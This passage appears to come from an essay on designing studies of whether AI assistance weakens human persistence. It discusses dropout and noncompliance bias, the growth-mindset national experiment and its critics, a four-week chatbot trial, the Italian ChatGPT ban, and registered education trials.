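Uneven dropout can make a study show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose two groups of 500 students are equally persistent, and 100 in each would give up early on the test. If 25 of those 100 leave the unaided group before the test because they are fed up with homework, and nobody leaves the AI group, the share giving up will be 15.8% (75 out of 475) in the unaided group and 20% in the AI group. That four-point gap is about 0.1 standard deviations, as large as the difference in skipping in Liu and colleagues' biggest experiment.

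The researchers should therefore report how many people left each group and when. They should pay everyone, including students who stopped doing the homework, to take the final tests. They should also show how the result would change if the missing people had been unusually quick or slow to give up.

### Keeping people away from AI

The unaided group may be the hardest part of the study to run. Some of its members will use AI secretly, and some people in the AI group will ignore the assistant. Suppose 30% of the unaided group use AI as much as the AI group does, and 10% of the AI group never use it. The groups then differ in AI use by only 60 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.2 would show up as a difference of only 0.12. Detecting that takes about 1,090 people per group, nearly three times the original figure.

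Dropping students who cheat from the analysis might make the estimate worse. If the least persistent students are the most likely to cheat, the unaided students who remain will be unusually persistent, and AI will look more harmful than it is. It is safer to compare all students by assigned group and accept the smaller effect.

To keep people in the unaided group from secretly using AI, an online writing experiment in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) blocked them from pasting text. The researchers also looked for anyone who typed a story with suspiciously few pauses and corrections. They excluded 35 people from their second study after such checks, but conceded that they could not catch someone who copied from another device while pretending to hesitate.

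Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants, then used a browser block and checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations. These measures catch ChatGPT use but could miss someone using a rival app on her phone. Researchers can prevent this by supervising participants during a test, but they can't supervise sixteen weeks of homework.

Recruiting people who have never used AI could bias a study, because such people are becoming unusual and those who avoid AI on principle may also be unusually fond of doing things for themselves. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and for at least fifteen minutes a day, so their trial could show what happens when regular users stop, which may differ from what happens when new users start. The heaviest users may also be the first to leave a study that asks them to stop. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily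 Unavailable!* followed only eleven people, chosen partly because they depended on AI for their work, and the researchers told them they could quit if they felt unable to continue.

Comparing a lot of AI help with a little might be more practical. If researchers gave one group an assistant that answers everything and another group an assistant that gives only hints, fewer people would have a reason to cheat. The result would show how the design of AI affects persistence, but not whether people would be better off without AI.

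### A national test of a belief

One large study has already tested whether changing a belief about ability changes how students do at school. The psychologist Carol Dweck, whose experiment on praising children influenced Vohs and Schooler, argues that students do better if they have a "growth mindset", the belief that people can develop their intelligence. The idea became popular in schools before anyone had tested it on a nationally representative sample.

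In *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*, Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019), including Dweck, tested the effect of teaching pupils that intelligence can change. The study included 12,490 American pupils aged about 14 or 15 in 65 schools. Half took two online sessions of about 25 minutes, which compared the brain to a muscle that gets stronger with use, and wrote advice for a younger pupil who was struggling. The others took similar sessions about how the brain works that didn't discuss whether intelligence can change.

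The main analysis covered the 6,320 pupils with below-average grades for their school. Their belief in fixed intelligence fell by 0.33 standard deviations, and their average grade at the end of the year was 0.10 points higher on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.16), or 0.11 standard deviations. The share of these pupils with an average below 2.0 fell from 46% to 41%.

Several features of the study would suit research on AI. One outside company recruited the schools and collected the data, and another prepared the grades for analysis without knowing how its decisions would affect the result. Teachers didn't know which pupils were in which group. Grades came from school records, so pupils couldn't raise them by telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. A team of statisticians who didn't know the hypotheses also reanalysed the data and found a positive effect.

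Yeager and colleagues also measured behaviour by asking pupils, at the end of the second session, to choose maths problems for a worksheet. Some problems were described as hard but instructive and others as easy. Grades improved more in schools where pupils in the comparison group had chosen more of the hard problems. The study didn't randomly assign pupils to schools, so this doesn't prove that classmates' attitudes made the difference. But it is a reason to run an AI study in many places, since students may be more likely to keep trying if their friends do.

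The effect on grades was a third the size of the effect on belief, which is useful for planning a study. If a message about AI shifted belief by 0.3 and effort by a third as much, or 0.1, a study would need the larger of the two samples above. The effect on effort may be even smaller, because the sessions also mentioned effort, and Yeager and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of those mentions from that of the belief.

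#### The argument over the result

Critics question the size and reliability of the effect. The psychologist Timothy Bates called such effects "minuscule" in Scientific American's *Debate Arises over Teaching "Growth Mindsets" to Motivate Students*, which also mentions a successful replication with more than 6,500 students in Norway.

*Do Growth Mindset Interventions Impact Students' Academic Achievement?* (Macnamara and Burgoyne, 2022) pooled 63 studies with 97,672 participants. The average effect on achievement was 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer significant after correction for publication bias. In the six best studies, the effect was 0.02, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.10. It was no larger in the 13 studies that had demonstrably changed students' mindsets (0.04). Similarly, the free-will texts had no more effect on antisocial behaviour when they changed belief.

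A rival meta-analysis had appeared in the same journal 21 days earlier, according to The Hechinger Report. *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results* gives the rival analysis's main estimates of the effect on academic performance as 0.14 in well-delivered programmes for groups that the original researchers expected to benefit, and 0.04 in other groups. Macnamara and Burgoyne object that researchers may have chosen some of the groups expected to benefit after seeing which ones improved.

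Yeager and colleagues say they named lower-achieving pupils as their target in a preregistered plan. Macnamara and Burgoyne, replying to their critics in *A Spotlight on Bias in the Growth Mindset Intervention Literature* (2023), say that Yeager's team wrote this plan after analysing part of the data. If so, the plan protects less against choosing a convenient analysis than readers might assume.

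The research organisation MDRC, which had prepared the grades, later published its own analysis, *Using a Growth Mindset Intervention to Help Ninth-Graders* (Zhu, Garcia and colleagues, 2019). It also found better grades, and MDRC describes the results as "substantively consistent" with the original ones. Macnamara and Burgoyne point out that MDRC's estimate for lower-achieving pupils was 0.06 grade points, compared with 0.10 in the original analysis. Both analyses used the same pupils, so MDRC's is a check on the statistics and not a replication.

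The evidence is more consistent with a small benefit for some pupils than with the "profound" effects Dweck once described. Gazmuri (2025), in *Can growth mindset interventions improve academic achievement?*, reviewed the randomised trials and concluded that such programmes may be worth running where they cost almost nothing.

The dispute is also a warning to anyone planning a study of AI, because by the time the two sides argued over the data, both knew which choices would favour them. A group that included the statistician Elizabeth Tipton, one of Yeager's co-authors, reanalysed Macnamara and Burgoyne's data and reported benefits for struggling students. Macnamara and Burgoyne replied that the group had changed the information for 22 of the 63 studies, often without explanation.

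It would be better if researchers who expect AI to weaken persistence designed the bookkeeping study with researchers who doubt it. Before anyone saw any data, both sides would agree on the tasks, the exclusions and a table of conclusions like the one above. They would then publish the plan and commit to publishing the result, whatever it was.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI have shown that people will stay in an AI experiment for much longer than 15 minutes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. (A different Fang led the meta-analysis of students' motivation.) They randomly assigned participants to nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with conversations that were personal, impersonal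 or on any topic. The final sample had 981 people.

Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, and this barely changed over the four weeks. According to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team preregistered its questions and paid each person $100 for completing the study.

The trial measured loneliness, time with other people and dependence on the chatbot, so it doesn't show how AI affects effort. A study of effort would also need to fix gaps in the trial's design. The most serious is that every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused the slight average fall in loneliness over the month. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused it.

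People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial scores. But the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used it. A breakup, for example, might lead someone to talk to the chatbot more and also leave her lonelier at the end of the month. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to use the chatbot for either five minutes or an hour a day.

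Five minutes a day is also very little compared with the time an office worker might spend using AI, and 47% of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week. For many of them, the experiment may have changed their use of AI only slightly.

With nine groups of about 109 people each, a comparison between any two would reliably detect only effects of about 0.38 or larger. Pooling them into three groups of 327, one for each way of talking to the chatbot, lowers that threshold to about 0.22. A similar trial with two groups, one of which gave up AI, could detect an effect of about 0.18 if everyone complied.

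### Bans, outages and staggered adoption

Governments or companies sometimes cut off access to AI for reasons unrelated to research. In spring 2023, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data-protection authority objected. Economists then used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

The method is called difference-in-differences. If Italians' output fell by 10% during the ban while output in similar countries fell by 2%, the researchers would attribute the other 8 points to the ban. This assumes that output would have changed by the same amount everywhere if ChatGPT had remained available in Italy. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) tested the assumption by repeating its analysis for April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. An apparent effect then would have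 been a sign that something else was different about Italy.

Two studies of the ban reached different conclusions about whom it affected and for how long. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found no systematic change in the total activity of programmers affiliated with an organisation. They released less finished software at first but recovered quickly, and people with older accounts were among those most affected. *Beyond Code* (2025) found no effect on more experienced users, but productivity fell by 15.2% among people new to the site. Their productivity hadn't fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement.

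Neither result is good evidence about motivation, because losing a tool can reduce people's output however motivated they are. The newcomers' slow recovery is more interesting because they had the tool back. *Beyond Code* suggests a lasting disruption to how they worked, but they might also have lost interest in their projects or moved on to something else.

Records of when people start and stop work would come closer to measuring effort, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* examined programmers' first and last activity of the day. But someone may work longer hours without AI simply because each job takes longer.

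AI outages are useful to study because nobody chooses when they happen. Researchers could check whether task abandonment rises more among heavy users than light users during an outage, compared with the same hour on other days. But most people expect the service to return soon and may just take a break, so outages are better for studying the immediate reaction to losing AI than a lasting habit.

Staggered adoption could provide the months of exposure that outages lack. Many schools and companies introduce AI to one department or site at a time. If they draw lots for the order, the sites still waiting become a fair comparison group, and nobody has to go without AI permanently. If managers chose the order, the most enthusiastic departments would probably go first, and their enthusiasm would look like an effect of AI. A company with forty offices could introduce an assistant in twenty of them,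 chosen at random, six months before the rest, and give workers in both groups the same paid problems to solve alone.

This design could also provide evidence about the third link. When everyone in an office gets AI at once, managers may change what they expect and colleagues may copy one another's habits. An experiment that assigns AI to individuals can't capture these effects. The drawback is that forty offices provide only forty independent units, however many people work in them.

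### Trials registered so far

Several teams have registered randomised trials of AI in education, but these trials mainly measure what students learn. Contractor and Reyes registered theirs in April 2025 and published a paper in July 2026. Students in their trial came back a week later for a supervised test without AI. A paid persistence test would add only a few minutes to a session like that.

Davis and Kumar (2026), in *Investigating the Retrieval Effect with and without AI Support*, plan to have college students practise recalling course material in class, some with an AI assistant. All the students will then do a graded exercise in a locked browser without AI, and the researchers will record how long they spend on it. They also list midterm exam scores as "measures of persistence", which presumably refers to whether the learning lasts. Time spent on the exercise is closer to persistence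 in the sense of continuing to try, and the exercise earns extra credit, which gives students a reason to try.

*From Autopilot to Co-Pilot* (Keskar et al., 2026) describes a planned trial comparing students who learn without AI with students who have access to it. Some of those with access will get training in writing prompts, and some of the trained students will earn a bonus for writing good ones. The researchers will check whether students' prompts complement their own effort, then give everyone a closed-book exam. If training changes how students use AI, the trial could provide better evidence about the effects of asking it for answers than Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which people chose how to use the assistant.
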